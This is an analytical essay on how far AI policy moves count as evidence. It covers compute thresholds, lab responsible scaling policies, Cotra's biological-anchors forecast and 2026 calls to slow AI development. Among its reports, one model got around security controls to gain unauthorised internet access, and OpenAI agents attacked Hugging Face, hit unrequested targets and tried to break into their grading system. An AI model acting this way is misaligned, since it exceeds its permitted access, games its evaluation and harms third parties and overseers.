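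When a governor doubts a method, consults experts and then signs it into law, that is better evidence for the method than if the governor had liked it from the start. The evidence would be stronger still if all the experts had been new to the question. The 23 reviewers of the draft report included Markus Anderljung, lead author of one of the four papers that Heim and Koessler list. He was only one reviewer, but in a field this small it is hard to find knowledgeable people who haven't already taken a side.

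Later state laws are even less independent. In March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described a private chat in which nine Democratic legislators from seven states share and adjust the text of AI bills. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, founded it after noticing that lobbyists went from state to state and sometimes said different things in each. Suppose all seven states passed the same rule, and each was 1.5 times as likely to pass it if it was sound than if it was not. An observer who began 40% confident that the rule was sound should become 92% confident if the states had decided separately, but only 50% confident if six of them had simply copied the seventh.

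The truth is probably in between, and closer to 50%. The members compare what lobbyists tell them, so they aren't copying blindly, and a false claim about costs is easier to spot when seven states have heard different versions of it. But all nine belong to one party and read each other's drafts, so a mistake one of them overlooks may end up in several laws. Axios doesn't report which clauses the group has shared, so its report doesn't prove that compute thresholds spread this way.

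The chat also affected what the legislators left out. Bores and his co-sponsor removed a section on independent audits from New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and saved it for another bill. They thought the section had become too weak and wanted stronger audits, and other members of the group worried that it would set an upper limit for audit laws elsewhere. Someone who read only the final law might wrongly conclude that New York had considered audits and found them useless.

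### Safety frameworks at the laboratories

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group that later became METR, proposed that AI companies publish "responsible scaling policies". Each company would list the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further with a model that had them, and would promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might require strong protection against theft and reliable blocking of requests for that help. Anthropic, which had worked with ARC Evals, had published such a policy a week earlier. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

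Supporters said the appeal was that people could agree on such a policy while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models next year wants the promise in writing, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects the promise to be no burden. This resembles a coalition magnet, except that a good framework specifies exactly what the company will do and when, so outsiders can later check whether the company did it.

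Companies had other reasons to sign. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. A company that wrote its own framework also chose its own tests, judged its own results and could change the document later. The sixteen companies in Seoul signed at one event, after governments had asked them to, and the promise would restrict them only if a test came out badly. Their signatures were therefore weak evidence that frameworks make AI safer.

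In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive offers another explanation of how safety practices spread (Amodei, 2026). He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* about a "social preference cascade", in which candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

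Even sincere recruits would give rivals a skewed picture, because Amodei asks only those who joined because of the practice to speak up. Rivals learn from them that the practice attracts staff. AI researchers may be better judges of a safety practice than most ministers, so its popularity with them could be modest evidence that it works. But researchers can also like a practice because it is visible and easy to explain at an interview. Amodei also runs the company that benefits from the story, and he doesn't name a practice or a rival that adopted it.

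In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause when its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change is more informative than Trump's revocation of the executive order because the laboratory frameworks depended on a prediction that companies would keep a voluntary promise to stop despite competition. The order didn't depend on a similar prediction about presidents. At the company most closely associated with the idea, the promise lasted less than two and a half years, which is strong evidence against that prediction. It isn't evidence for or against another part of the idea, that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in time to act on it. Companies still use such tests.

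Incidents in 2026 also showed that a framework focused mainly on release can come too late. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that a model inside OpenAI got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access before any release. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

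The same article reports that Amodei wants regulators to block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. His plan is close to the 2023 proposal, except that an agency would set the thresholds and companies couldn't opt out. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Anthropic's retreat in February supports his argument, whatever the company's reasons were.

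### A forecast for a funder

Ajeya Cotra circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. She wanted to estimate when someone would build transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her forecast underlies the strategic idea that funders should spend heavily on AI risk now because such systems could arrive within a few decades.

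Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Because nobody knew, she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was roughly the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Others combined the size of the brain with estimates of how much data a model of that size would need. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and developers would increase their spending. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

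Open Philanthropy's use of the report is hard to read as an endorsement. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, relied on the report in a widely read 2021 essay series arguing for taking AI seriously this century. But Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the organisation had made AI risk a priority before the report appeared. Cotra was also on its staff, which fits Romsdahl's observation that agencies use in-house research most. The report may still have affected how much the funder spent and how confidently it argued.

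The best-known early critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that AI would use computing power differently from brains or evolution, so the amount they used is almost useless for estimating how much AI will need. Karnofsky replied that he used the report mainly to put rough limits on the date, and that it made it hard to be confident that transformative AI was far away. That claim is much weaker than a median of 2050 and easier to defend.

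Some of Cotra's inputs can now be checked. She assumed that the computing power available per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, which is close to the estimate of 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed halved about every eight months. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years.

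Small differences in these rates move the date a long way. Suppose that in 2020 a transformative model needed ten billion times more compute than anyone could afford:

| | Algorithms | Affordable compute | Gap shrinks each year by a factor of | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | need halves every 2.5 years | price halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 | 2.5 | 26 |
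| Later estimates | need halves every 8 months | grows 4 times a year | 11.3 | 9.5 |

The fourfold annual growth is Heim and Koessler's figure for training compute since 2010. The growth in the second row is too fast for a long forecast, because spending can't keep rising at that rate, and the row leaves out Cotra's rapid early rise. But it shows how two of her inputs, rather than the anchors, could have made the date too late. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

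Nobody can say yet whether the forecast was right. It gave a real chance to dates well before 2050, so an early arrival wouldn't refute it, and as of 2026, 2050 is still 24 years away. The case for its soundness is mixed. The report laid out its assumptions so clearly that other people could replace them one at a time, which is rare in this field. But its central date depended on weights for the anchors that nobody could test.

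Open Philanthropy's decision to spend didn't depend on its median date for transformative AI. If a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 or 20 years is enough to justify the spending, then a median of 2040, 2050 or 2060 leads to the same decision, so the decision isn't evidence for any of those dates. The date matters more for choosing grants. Paying for a doctorate makes sense if the student will have 20 years to use it, but a funder who expects transformative AI in five years should probably hire people who already know the subject. The mix of grants would therefore have revealed more about the funder's beliefs on timing than the total did.

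### Slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it, but no leading lab paused its training.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. These endorsements are not evidence for the 2023 letter, because support for "slowing down" can mean anything from a six-month halt to giving an outside evaluator access. Amodei says that a pause "made little sense" at the time of the letter, and that pacing doesn't mean halting training. In November he still called a pause both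 infeasible and undesirable. His plan has three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some people who worry a great deal about AI also reject the letter, including thezvi, who calls it a mistake in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

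Amodei says he changed his mind because extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to control stronger ones. He thinks current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study directly. If he is right, the advice to slow down was unsound in 2023 and became sound later. A signatory of the letter could answer that governments could have used the time in 2023 to write laws and build agencies, however weak the models were. Amodei lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

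Amodei's two reasons for acting in 2026 are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

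The attack gave new evidence about some of the claims behind slowing down. It showed that a leading laboratory could lose control of its agents, and it gave researchers a specific case to study. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The attack provided much less evidence that rivals would honour an agreement to slow down, or that a year's delay would be long enough to fix the problem. Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months also depends on how fast capabilities grow, which can't be inferred from a single attack.

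The attack also opened a policy window. We can separate the effect of that window from the evidence by looking for people who made the case on other grounds. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and they don't mention the attack. They want the ability to slow down, which is less than Amodei asked for two months later, but the idea clearly had support inside the laboratories that didn't depend on the attack.

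For an observer who had already read the reports on the attack, the endorsements were further evidence only if the laboratory heads knew something the reports didn't include. Suppose the observer was 40% confident that slowing down was sound, and the reports were twice as likely to look as they did if it was sound than if it wasn't. Reading them should raise that confidence to 57%. If the laboratory heads were reacting to the same reports, their endorsements shouldn't change it. If they had also seen worrying results from unreleased models, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the observer's confidence should rise to 67%. They may well have seen such results. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, says that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now think releasing the strongest models their companies have built would be unsafe, and that Amodei has confirmed some of that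 reporting. The other laboratories all responded to one essay within hours, so their endorsements shouldn't count as four separate judgements.

### Who gains from a slower race

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. This makes his change of mind harder to interpret. Amodei says the models became worth studying between 2023 and 2026. His company also moved into the lead during those years, and either change could explain why he came to favor slowing down.

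Self-interest could explain almost any endorsement of a slowdown, though. A leader can want one to keep its place, and a company that has fallen behind can want one to catch up. An observer therefore learns little about a particular endorsement by finding a selfish motive for it, and can learn more from what companies give up. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, at what it called a competitive cost. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after its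 shares began trading, when a delay could worry new investors.

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. A company that thought the longer wait was worth any competitive disadvantage would have adopted it alone, so the difference suggests how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept for safety while its rivals carry on. One would also expect this difference if Amodei is right that only a law can make everyone slow down.

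David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that adapt small models can't. According to Diario TI, Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, which partly addresses this objection, but a newcomer about to reach the frontier would still have to pay for evaluators just as it began to compete. A rule can protect the companies that propose it and also make AI safer, so the charge of capture is a reason to read the proposal closely but doesn't settle whether it would work.

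### The president and the months since

President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said won't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his position to the rivalry with China and his preference for minimal regulation.

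The point about China is a serious objection, and Amodei partly accepts it. He also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he pairs slower development with tighter controls on chip exports. The two men disagree about whether the United States can give up some of its lead for safety and still stay ahead. That depends on how large the lead is, how well export controls work and whether China would slow down as well. The attack on Hugging Face, the endorsements and Trump's refusal provide little evidence about any of these. A president who opposes nearly all regulation of AI would have been almost as likely to reject a sound plan as an unsound one.

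His government has still taken some of the smaller steps. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Amodei says advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI's "bad elements" needed very careful management, but that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". Only the first version would leave room for strict American rules. The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), he said that he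 and President Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". He gave no specifics, so the agreement isn't yet evidence for any particular way of slowing down.

On 30 November Amodei published his outline for a law. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement. According to the Business Times, safety legislation has become more likely because of public concern and the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections.

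An election can change what Congress passes without anyone learning more about whether slower development is safer. If a law does pass, its contents will be more informative than the vote. Requiring embedded evaluators would change little for Anthropic, which has already let them in, and Congress could do it just to show it had done something. A compulsory 60-day wait would make every leading laboratory lose two months of work on its next model, so legislators would have less reason to accept the wait unless the incident reports had convinced them.
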